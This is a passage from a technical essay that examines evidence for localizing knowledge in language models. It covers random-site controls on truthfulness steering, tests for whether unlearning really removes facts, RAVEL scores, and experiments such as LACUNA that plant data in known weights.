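Two other language models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Measuring informativeness catches an important side effect, since a model can avoid false statements by giving noncommittal answers that are not much use. The main score was the average truthfulness multiplied by the average informativeness.

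Wang and Veitch then applied ITI to 16 random sets of 16 heads, at varying strengths. The chosen heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). They also had a better balance between truthfulness and informativeness, and a better trade-off between accuracy on multiple-choice questions and KL divergence from the original model. Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the standards of most published work, this would be a convincing localization with an unusually good control.

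### The same heads with a better intervention

ITI uses the same averages at every site, but nothing guarantees that they give the best edit there. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit at each site directly, using a method that makes the truthful answer in each pair more likely than the untruthful one, up to a limit. The edit adds

(a · o) × W b

to the residual stream. Here o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that writes this output to the stream. Training chooses two lists of numbers: b, the direction of the edit, and a, which sets its strength for each input. To confine the edit to certain heads, they fixed b at zero for all the others.

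With this intervention, training the edit on only the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training it on every head in the model. But the same random sets that had failed under ITI now often worked just as well, so the chosen heads no longer had an advantage in generated answers.

Sixteen heads might be enough to control anything, so Wang and Veitch also tried single heads. They drew 24 at random and found five that each worked as well as training the edit on all the heads. None of the five had an accurate probe, so the original method would not have chosen them. If the same share held for the whole model, about 210 of the 1,024 heads would work. With a sample of only 24, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

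Only b was limited to the chosen heads, while a could use the output of every head in the same layer. An edit that wrote through one random head could therefore get its information about truthfulness from the other 31. Limiting a in the same way would make the test stricter.

### How a weak intervention made the chosen heads look cleaner

ITI chose its heads and computed its steering directions from the same kind of data. If a head's activations differ clearly between true and false answers, its probe is accurate and the difference between the average activations is easy to estimate. In other heads, the estimate may be mostly noise.

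Suppose, with invented figures, that each of a head's 128 activations varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that a researcher averages 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers. Chance alone then gives the difference between the two averages a length of about √(128 × 2/1,000), or 0.5. These are the results for two heads:

| | Length of the true difference | Cosine between the estimated and true directions |
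|---|---|---|
| Chosen head | 2 | 2/√(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.97 |
| Random head | 0.1 | 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.20 |

To move the random head as far in the true direction, the researcher must steer it about five times as hard. Nearly all of that push goes in irrelevant directions, which doesn't improve truthfulness and may do damage. So the chosen head will have a better trade-off curve even if both heads could control truthfulness equally well. Training the edit at each site removes this disadvantage, because training can find a useful direction even if it doesn't show up in the averages.

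Training settings can create a similar handicap. Wang and Veitch needed a learning rate of 0.0001 for all the heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that training fewer weights, in this case randomly chosen ones, required a higher learning rate. A random selection could match standard methods, but with only 0.001% of the weights the best learning rate was as high as 0.1, which would normally make training unstable. Someone who tuned the learning rate only at the chosen site, or only at a large one, might wrongly conclude that other sites don't work.

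### Controlled from many places, computed in one

The main objection to these experiments is that changing a behaviour from many places doesn't show that the model computes it in many places. A model could compute something in one place, and an intervention at any later point the result passes through could still change it. Similarly, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what the model has gathered at others. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found the same flexibility with steering vectors. It trained a vector at one layer at a time to improve a model's reasoning, and most layers gave an improvement.

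Kadir and Sonntag found direct evidence that steering can fail to identify attention heads that a model relies on. One of their chosen sets steered the model about as well as the average random set (0.148 against 0.147). They then blocked the same heads from attending to the image and measured how much less likely the correct answer became, subtracting any drop on questions with an unrelated image. The remaining drop was 0.126 for the chosen heads, while 250 random sets averaged −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

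The objection is right that failing a random-site control doesn't refute a localization. But such a failure does mean that the successful edit was never good evidence for the localization, because an edit elsewhere would have succeeded too.

The optimized edits may also have installed a new behaviour and left the old mechanism unused. Even the edit through a single head had 4,224 adjustable numbers (4,096 in a and 128 in b), which training fitted to thousands of pairs of answers. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit of this mathematical form can work through a dormant pathway. Shih, Winnicki and Darve found a related problem in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They studied steering vectors that made one model put verbs in the past tense and another translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical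 change in activations when the models did these tasks without steering. When scaled down to that typical size, the vectors had little effect.

This objection applies equally to the chosen heads. If training can install truthfulness at a random site, it can also do so at the chosen one, so success there is not evidence that the edit used the model's own mechanism. A fairer test would limit the size of the edit and check whether the chosen site needs a smaller edit for the same effect. Too strict a limit would bring back the problem with ITI, so it is best to compare the sites at several limits.

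After optimization, the chosen heads kept one advantage over the random heads, slightly better multiple-choice scores, though the gap was smaller than under ITI. These scores depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, and a model can rank the true answer first among them and still write a different one. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may matter for the model's knowledge rather than for the text it generates, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence. The advantage may also come partly from how the heads were selected, because the probes used to select them were trained on fixed answers to the same kind of question.

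### How much a passed control is worth

A random-site control shows how strongly a good result can support the chosen site. If a share f of wrong sites produce an equally good result, the likelihood ratio from the odds calculation can't exceed 1/f, even if every right site would produce that result. For single heads in Alpaca, f was about 5/24, so the limit is 4.8. A researcher who started with a 20% chance of having the right head could raise it to at most 55%. This calculation assumes that all the random heads are wrong, which may be incorrect if the mechanism is spread over many heads. It also covers only truthfulness and informativeness, and a wider set of side-effect tests might or might not separate the chosen heads from the random ones.

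A chosen site that outperforms every random site is unusual, but it may still not contain the mechanism. Heads that read digits would beat nearly any random set of heads at stopping a model from adding, because few random sets contain anything that addition depends on. Drawing more random sites wouldn't reveal that these heads read the digits rather than add them. The comparison also needs sites that are wrong but plausible, such as heads that the same selection method picks for a related task. Kadir and Sonntag used such a control when they blocked the 100 heads that attend most to images in general. The result was −0.002, so heavy attention to images could not explain why the model needed the heads they had chosen.

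## Adding tests that side effects cannot replace

An edit that only suppresses a fact can have the same target effect and side effects as one that removes it, so a researcher has to check separately whether the old fact is still in the model. Researchers usually do this by asking about the fact in another format, retraining the model on some of the removed facts, or probing the model's activations.

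### Asking in another format

Editing and unlearning methods often train on a single wording, such as "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". A multiple-choice question about the same athlete may make the model retrieve the knowledge in a different way. If an edited model says that a basketball player plays golf, but still picks basketball from a list of four sports, the old fact is probably still there. This test is easy to run because it doesn't require training or access to the model's activations.

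A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because the edit may have made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general. The researcher should therefore also ask multiple-choice questions about facts the model was supposed to keep.

The result can also depend on how the researcher scores the answers. One method takes the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest probability, and another takes the most probable answer text. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that retraining restored unlearned models' accuracy on biology questions by the first method but often not by the second. When they added a prefix optimized to bring back forgotten answers, accuracy was 53.9% when they scored letters and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

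An optimized prefix may itself supply the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues made a prefix using a Llama model that they had trained on the test questions. When they gave this prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Ordinary rewording is much less likely to have this problem. The researchers recommend reporting results for every format, because the ranking of unlearning methods can change between formats.

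### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The model has lost the fact only if its weights would be the same had the true answer been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

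I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights, and U the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

This can't be calculated for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Choose independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
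3. Retrain it on one part of the facts, T.
4. Test it on the remaining part, V.

Since T contains no information about V, any knowledge of V must have stayed in the weights. Retraining on T can make V accessible again because the same unlearning run hid both. Deeb and Roger retrained on four fifths of the facts and tested on the last fifth, while some later researchers used halves. The main measure is

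recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

Three unlearning methods, tested mainly on Llama 3 8B at strengths that lowered accuracy on retained tasks by at most 5%, had large target effects and small side effects but removed very little of the targeted information. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88%.

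Greater damage to a model's other abilities does not necessarily mean that the targeted knowledge was removed more thoroughly. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained tasks fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

Because the questions are multiple choice, the recovery rate can be well above zero even when the knowledge has been completely removed. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model guesses at random among four options, the unlearned model scores about 25%, and the recovery rate is 25/80, or 31%.

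### When retraining teaches a pattern

The test depends on the facts being independent. Feng, Xu and colleagues checked this for TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so couldn't have been trained on the answers. Training it on some of the questions made it significantly better at questions about other authors. There was no forgotten knowledge to restore, so the model must have learned a pattern in how the questions or answers were written.

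As with restoring features, the remedy is a control that gives the same treatment to a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with random birth years for made-up people. Their best score was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that excess could come from reporting the best result over several learning rates and training lengths, so the control needs the same search as the real test.

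Retraining can also miss knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not help recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case of this kind. They taught a model the random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned years to 83%, so the test worked here, but more natural ways of hiding facts may be harder to undo.

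The design doesn't suit abilities such as programming, which researchers can't easily divide into independent parts.

### Probing activations

A probe can check for the old fact before the model answers. The researcher trains the probe on activations for retained facts, for example to tell basketball players from baseball players, and then applies it to the edited athletes. The training data should exclude the edited athletes, because a probe trained on them could memorize their sports.

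A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The information can be left over from earlier processing and never affect the answer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a probe for whether a statement is true. They ranked a sparse autoencoder's features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

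The team then ablated equal numbers of features from each group. On average over five samples, ablating features near the top of both rankings changed 10.5% of the model's answers, compared with 5.9% for features important only to the probe and 1.0% for random features. Ablating the features important only to the probe changed the probe's reading the most, so the model relies on only part of what the probe detects.

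Knowledge can remain in a model even when a probe fails to find it. Deeb and Roger note that probes don't reach high accuracy after unlearning with RMU, although carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. Probes read activations, and a fact stored in the weights may not appear in them if the prompt doesn't cause the model to look it up.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

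In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used all three tests to compare ways of choosing which parts of a model to edit. They relied on earlier research that divides factual recall into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, fairly early MLP layers look up the athlete and add information such as the sport to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract the sport and turn it into the next word.

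Causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, choose components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected these output-based methods to favour the extraction stage, which many facts share. They predicted that edits there would appear more precise but leave the knowledge in the model, where another kind of question might still retrieve it.

To find the lookup stage for athletes, the team trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where the probe's accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such a probe, so for those facts the team first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLP layers that affect the answer through those components.

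The experiments used these tasks:

- Give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, from a set of 1,567 athletes in three sports.
- Change the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf.
- Make the model forget every athlete's sport for one of the three sports.
- Edit 16 or 64 CounterFact facts together, or 64 in four batches.

For each site, the team fine-tuned only the chosen components. The training objective also rewarded the model for retaining other facts and predicting ordinary text, so some of the low side effects came from that objective. The output-based, lookup and random sites had the same number of trainable weights. The other baselines were random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model.

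When Guo and colleagues edited the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, the lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than after the other edits. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old facts after output-based edits, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right about 33% of the time, so the 20% result is not evidence that the old facts survived.

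After output-based edits, probes could still decode the old sport almost perfectly from early layers. This was partly unavoidable, because editing late layers can't change activations in earlier ones. The probe result confirms that the old fact was still there, but the test favored lookup edits from the start.

### Similar side effects, very different robustness

On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, edits at other sites did only slightly more damage than lookup edits. The contrast is clearest in the task of forgetting every basketball player's sport:

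| Site | Accuracy on forgotten facts, original wording | Accuracy on forgotten facts, multiple choice | Accuracy on retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
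| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching left the retained facts intact and completely removed the forgotten ones when tested with the original wording. Those two results alone would favour it over the lookup layers, even though the model still answered 77% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The lookup layers did best on MMLU, about one point ahead of attribution patching. The prediction that output-based edits would look more precise was right for retained facts but wrong for MMLU and neighbouring facts. The differences were small in each case.

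Side effects became more informative when the team measured the target effect more thoroughly. In a related experiment, they set different numbers of chosen weights within each site to zero. When they tested forgetting with the original wording, editing any of the localized sites could make the model forget basketball with little loss on MMLU, but when they tested it with multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers gave the best trade-off between forgetting and MMLU loss. A trade-off curve can therefore favour the wrong site if researchers measure the target effect in only one format.

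The result is less decisive as evidence for localization. Guo and colleagues describe several baselines as competitive with the lookup layers after retraining, including random components, random MLP layers and the whole model. Some baselines were also competitive on the probing test in Gemma-2-9B. Resistance to retraining is therefore not unique to the lookup layers, though they did better than every other site on multiple choice. Guo and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for only three of the sites and reused those settings for the rest, which may have put some baselines at a disadvantage.

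The retraining test distinguished between the sites in only one kind of task. In the task that changed every athlete in one sport to golf, retraining on half of the athletes restored the correct sport for all the others at every site, because the model only had to learn that they all played the same sport. With CounterFact, retraining recovered less than 7% at every site, so the test couldn't distinguish between them there either.

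Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely predicts where edits work. Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but suggest that a different kind of localization can help when a successful edit must do more than change the answer to the same prompt.

### RAVEL and a joint score

A single score can also combine side effects with the target effect. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a score to test whether a method can find the part of a model's activations that represents one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. The researcher copies that part from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If the method has found the continent and nothing else, the model should now output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language.

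The score has two parts:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about another attribute for which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes.

joint score = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Here is an example with invented figures, in which a researcher tries to change only the continent for many pairs of cities:

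| Attribute | Correct answer for Paris after copying from Tokyo | Correct answers over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | 80% |
| Country | France | 60% |
| Language | French | 90% |

Cause is 80%, Iso is (60 + 90)/2 = 75%, and the joint score is their average, 77.5%. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause of 0% and an Iso of 100%, so its joint score is 50%. One that swaps every attribute also scores 50%, with a Cause of 100% and an Iso of 0%.

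Some of the published scores are therefore weaker than they first appear. On Llama2-7B, with entities not seen in training, sparse autoencoders scored 48.6%, slightly less than doing nothing would have scored. The best existing method, distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 56.5%. It trains a set of directions so that copying the activations along them changes the target attribute. Huang, Wu and colleagues raised the score to 60.1% by also training the directions to leave other attributes unchanged. Copying more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so reporting the two parts separately is more informative.

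A low Iso score may also come from the model rather than the method. Every supervised method tested had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude.

Iso also treats some entailed changes as side effects. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, RAVEL requires the continent to remain Europe, whereas RippleEdits would require it to become Asia. RAVEL's rule makes sense for testing a claim to have isolated the country attribute, but not for testing an edit meant to change a fact and its consequences.

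The same kind of average can combine side effects with robustness. For Guo and colleagues' basketball task, the score can be the mean of accuracy on retained facts and the error rate on multiple-choice questions about forgotten facts. Editing the lookup layers scores (99.5 + 89.0)/2 = 94%, editing the whole model scores 89%, and editing the components chosen by attribution patching scores 62%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the multiple-choice error rate.

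### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes part of RAVEL in a broader benchmark of interpretability methods. Half of its test questions ask about the attribute that should change and half about another attribute, so leaving the model unchanged again scores about 50%. Averaged over two models and three attributes, with the best layer for each, DAS scored 73%, selecting individual neurons 66%, selecting sparse autoencoder features 62%, and copying the whole activation 58%.

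Progress since then has been uneven. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Only one team entered the part that includes RAVEL, but it made significant gains, partly by using non-linear methods. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) reported a new method that scored below DAS in all six RAVEL comparisons but above the other published methods in all but one. Researchers also use RAVEL's two scores for more specific purposes. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses them to find the inputs on which a proposed mechanism fails.

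None of these scores tests whether knowledge remains in the model after an edit, so retraining and questions in other formats are still needed. Neither those tests nor probes can replace measuring side effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied features in two small models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features predicted only one of these properties, but steering the best feature for one property often changed several others.

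## Experiments in which the right location is known

To measure how often low side effects indicate the right site, researchers need some cases in which they already know the right site. They don't know it in an ordinary language model, where causal tracing might point to layer 6 and a probe to layer 12, with no independent way to decide between them.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that using an attribution method to define the right location is circular. Attribution methods score each part of a model by how much it seems to contribute to an output, so a researcher could treat the top-scoring weights as the right location and check whether interventions there do less damage. According to *LACUNA*, this measures only whether a localization agrees with the attribution method, and both could be wrong.

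Attribution methods also give conflicting results. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, describe two studies of image classifiers that located memorized training examples in the last layers, and a third that found them scattered throughout the network. They developed a way of choosing weights that led to better forgetting and higher test accuracy than earlier localized methods. These results are a good reason to use the method for unlearning, but they don't show that the chosen weights held the memorized examples, because the only evidence for that is how well the unlearning worked.

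Researchers can know the right location by choosing where the model stores new knowledge. They pick some weights and train the model on new facts while letting only those weights change, so everything the model learns from this training must be in them. They can then intervene on those weights and on others to measure the two rates in the odds formula, one for right sites and one for wrong sites.

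### Facts planted in a tenth of the value vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, using the TOFU questions about invented authors. They planted the facts in value vectors, which are the rows of an MLP layer's second weight matrix. The layer's output is a weighted sum of them:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

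The value vectors v are the same for every input, while the layer computes the coefficients m from the text. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train the model on 90% of the questions (the retain set) and let all its weights change. The result is a reference model that has not been trained on the other 10%.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random. Train the reference model on the remaining questions (the forget set), and let only these vectors change.
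3. Choose another 10% of the value vectors at random from the rest.
4. Unlearn the forget set twice, once by changing only the vectors that hold the facts and once by changing only the other vectors.

Lee and colleagues repeated this with four unlearning methods. Two of them, WGA and RMU, also appear in the entanglement experiment described earlier. The third, DPO, trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The fourth, NPO, is a variant of DPO that uses only the original answer, as an example to avoid.

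They compared the two regions with two measures. The first starts from extraction strength, which is high if the model needs to see little of an answer before it can complete the rest:

extraction strength = 1 − (answer tokens the model needs to see / length of the answer)

A model that can finish a 20-token answer after seeing five tokens has an extraction strength of 0.75. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average on the retain set. AUES is the area under the trade-off curve between the two. To get points along the curve, the team ran unlearning until forget strength was almost 1, then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%.

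The second measure, MU95, is TOFU's forgetting score when the model's utility has fallen to 95% of its original value, which allows forgetting to be compared at a fixed level of damage. The scores are negative, and higher is better.

| Method | Model | AUES, right region | AUES, random region | MU95, right region | MU95, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Llama | 0.593 | 0.586 | −10.00 | −10.33 |
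| WGA | OLMo | 0.605 | 0.609 | −13.77 | −13.88 |
| NPO | Llama | 0.619 | 0.625 | −8.56 | −9.45 |
| NPO | OLMo | 0.639 | 0.638 | −14.33 | −14.19 |
| DPO | Llama | 0.492 | 0.497 | −13.60 | −13.26 |
| DPO | OLMo | 0.568 | 0.561 | −13.52 | −13.62 |
| RMU | Llama | 0.502 | 0.506 | −13.64 | −13.75 |
| RMU | OLMo | 0.439 | 0.437 | −13.62 | −12.95 |

The right region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce, and every p-value was above 0.3. Each figure averages only five runs, so a single comparison could miss a modest advantage. The eight AUES comparisons together make one unlikely, since the right region scored 0.0003 lower on average. The choice of unlearning method mattered far more, with a gap of about 0.13 between the best and worst methods in Llama and 0.20 in OLMo. A smaller test on invented personal records also found no reliable difference (0.482 for the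 right region and 0.473 for the random one, p = 0.44).

In this experiment, a good trade-off was about equally likely at right and wrong sites, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A researcher who put the chance of having the right region at 20% would still put it at about 20% after seeing a good trade-off.

I think the main reason is that the right region was used for more than the planted facts. Lee and colleagues chose it at random from an ordinary network, so its vectors already contributed to the model's other abilities. The random comparison region was the same size and came from the same network, so changing it put about as many other abilities at risk.

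Lee and colleagues also tested three published localization methods on models that had learned the TOFU facts by updating all their weights. Activations picks the value vectors that contribute most to the layer's output. MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients to look for weights that matter for the forget set but can be changed with little effect on the retain set. They applied NPO unlearning only to the top 10% of vectors from each method, and to random sets of the same size for comparison. The random sets beat all three methods on both measures in both models. In OLMo, for example, the random sets had an average AUES of 0.582, while the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

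The smallest gap in AUES, 0.004 for WAGLE in Llama, is within the normal variation between random sets. WAGLE was slightly ahead on AUES in two of three follow-up tests but had a worse MU95 in all three. These results show that all three methods fail a random-site control, but not where the facts were, since no one had confined the facts to a region.

### How the wrong region can undo the change

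Ordinary unlearning methods optimize only the model's final output, and many different weight changes can produce the same output. Lee and colleagues suspected that this might hide the advantage of the right region. They therefore tried a stricter objective on Llama, under which the output of every MLP layer had to match that of the same layer in the reference model. Random regions could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right region could.

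A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer has two value vectors, each a single number, and both coefficients are 1 on a question about an invented author. Training stores the author's birthplace by raising v₁ from 2 to 5. A researcher can restore the old output by lowering v₁ by 3 or by lowering v₂ by 3:

| Coefficients on the question | Output error after lowering v₁ | Output error after lowering v₂ |
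|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | −3 |

The two repairs give identical results on the original question, but the second leaves the planted change fully in effect on a question that uses only v₁ and adds a new error on one that uses only v₂. A real region contains many thousands of value vectors, so training can cancel the planted facts on the forget set in many ways that disturb the retain set very little.

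Matching the reference model on the tested questions therefore doesn't prove that the planted facts are gone. Checking that would require asking in a different format or retraining the model on some of the facts, but Lee and colleagues measured only the trade-off.

### Personal data in separate weights

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, released in July 2026, to test whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the knowledge. They continued training a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model and a 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 model on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5% of the weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the model's weights.

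Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set. The team tested email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, using 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each. The forget and retain sets always used different kinds of data, because some methods did poorly when both used the same kind. This makes the test easier than many real requests, such as deleting one customer's phone number while keeping another's.

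To measure localization precision, the researchers gave each weight several scores, based on how much unlearning changed it or how far the change reversed the original training. For each score, they calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. The researchers reported the most favourable result for each method.

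They compared three existing methods with an "oracle" called OracleGrad, which knows the right weights and can change only those. It uses a simple algorithm, Gradient Difference, which makes the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose which parts to change, while SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, does not restrict its changes to a chosen site. These are the results for forgetting email addresses:

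| Model | Method | Forget set: correct tokens | Retain set: correct tokens | Retain set: probability of the answer | Change in MMLU | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 4.5% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.7% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
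| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO made the smaller model forget most of the email addresses. The model kept the retained data and lost less than two points on MMLU, but the changes to its weights were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored. Someone who looked only at the output scores could easily have concluded that SimNPO had changed the right weights.

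AlphaEdit had the smallest effect on MMLU, changing scores by at most 0.4 points across both models and all four kinds of data. But it also caused the least forgetting in every case, so its side effects can't be fairly compared with those of methods that caused more. When the team applied it more strongly, performance on the forget and retain sets fell at almost the same rate.

MemFlex in the larger model is a better example of a misleadingly clean result. It matched the oracle on forgetting, on the tokens of retained answers and on MMLU, even though its localization precision was exactly at chance. The only sign of damage was that the probability of the retained answers had fallen to about zero, which a side-effect test based on accuracy would have missed. A model can get every token right and still give the whole answer a tiny probability. If the correct token is the top choice at each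 of 15 positions but has a probability of only 30%, the full answer has a probability of 0.3¹⁵, or about 1 in 70 million.

Other tests revealed side effects of SimNPO. It lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data. When the smaller model was made to forget email addresses, SimNPO lowered its score on a set of easy science questions by 18 points, while the oracle gained two. Scores on that set change in steps of two points, as they would if it had only 50 questions, so the oracle's gain is not meaningful, but the 18-point loss probably is.

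### Whether the oracle won because of its location

Across the two models and four kinds of data, the three existing methods produced 24 results, none of which matched the oracle on all three of forgetting, retained data and general benchmarks. This looks like good evidence that a thorough side-effect test can identify the right site.

The oracle differed from the other methods in algorithm as well as location. Only the oracle used Gradient Difference, and Lee and colleagues' results show how much the algorithm alone can matter. Boglioni and colleagues report no control in which Gradient Difference changes an equally large random set of weights. That control would be easy to add because the six groups use 30% of the eligible weights. A researcher could draw a random 15% from the other 70% and run the same algorithm there with the same amount of tuning.

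The 24 results also come from only three algorithms. If we count each algorithm as one trial, all three failed, but the true pass rate at wrong sites could still be as high as 63%, since three failures would then occur about 5% of the time (0.37³). The likelihood ratio for a pass could therefore be as low as 1.6 (1/0.63), even if right sites always pass. LACUNA shows that existing methods can forget well while changing the wrong weights, but it doesn't yet show how often a clean result is good evidence that the weights are right.

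### Whether the data came back

Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten data. They briefly trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had data leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the least, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a lot. AlphaEdit's result is unsurprising because it had left much of the data accessible even before this extra training.

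Changing the right weights gave no advantage for phone and driver's licence numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The two methods leaked the licence numbers of exactly the same people, so those records may just be hard to forget. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Changing the right weights was therefore not necessary to withstand this attack, although the methods might differ again under a stronger one.

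Email addresses are also easier to guess than licence numbers, because they often contain the person's name. With 200 attempts, some of the apparent leaks could be lucky guesses. Running the attack on a model whose training data did not include these people would show how many of the leaks are guesses.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found no advantage for the right weights, while Boglioni and colleagues found a large one. Their results differ partly because they measured different outcomes. Changing the wrong region can cancel planted facts on the tested questions but leave them easy to restore, so changing the right region could have the same trade-off but produce more durable forgetting. Guo and colleagues likewise found that, for natural facts, edits at different sites had similar side effects but held up very differently under other tests.

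That can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle in LACUNA also had a better trade-off. The way the researchers planted the data probably contributed. Boglioni and colleagues stored the forget and retain sets in separate weights, so the oracle could not overwrite any weight in which training had stored the retained data. That separation partly ensured low damage to the retain set. Lee and colleagues' experiment had no such protection, because they trained the retain set into all the weights, and the correct region held about as much of it as the random region did.

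The remaining difference is that Lee and colleagues used the same algorithm in both regions, while Boglioni and colleagues did not. This makes Lee and colleagues' study the cleaner test of whether location affects the trade-off, but only Boglioni and colleagues tested for resurfacing. Running that test on Lee and colleagues' models and adding a random region to LACUNA would settle most of the disagreement.

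### Training a model so that knowledge can be cut out

In another group of experiments, researchers plant knowledge in a network so that they can remove it cleanly. Their basic tool is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, a gradient determines how each weight changes. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by masks that depend on the training example, so the researcher controls which data change which weights. LACUNA uses the same idea.

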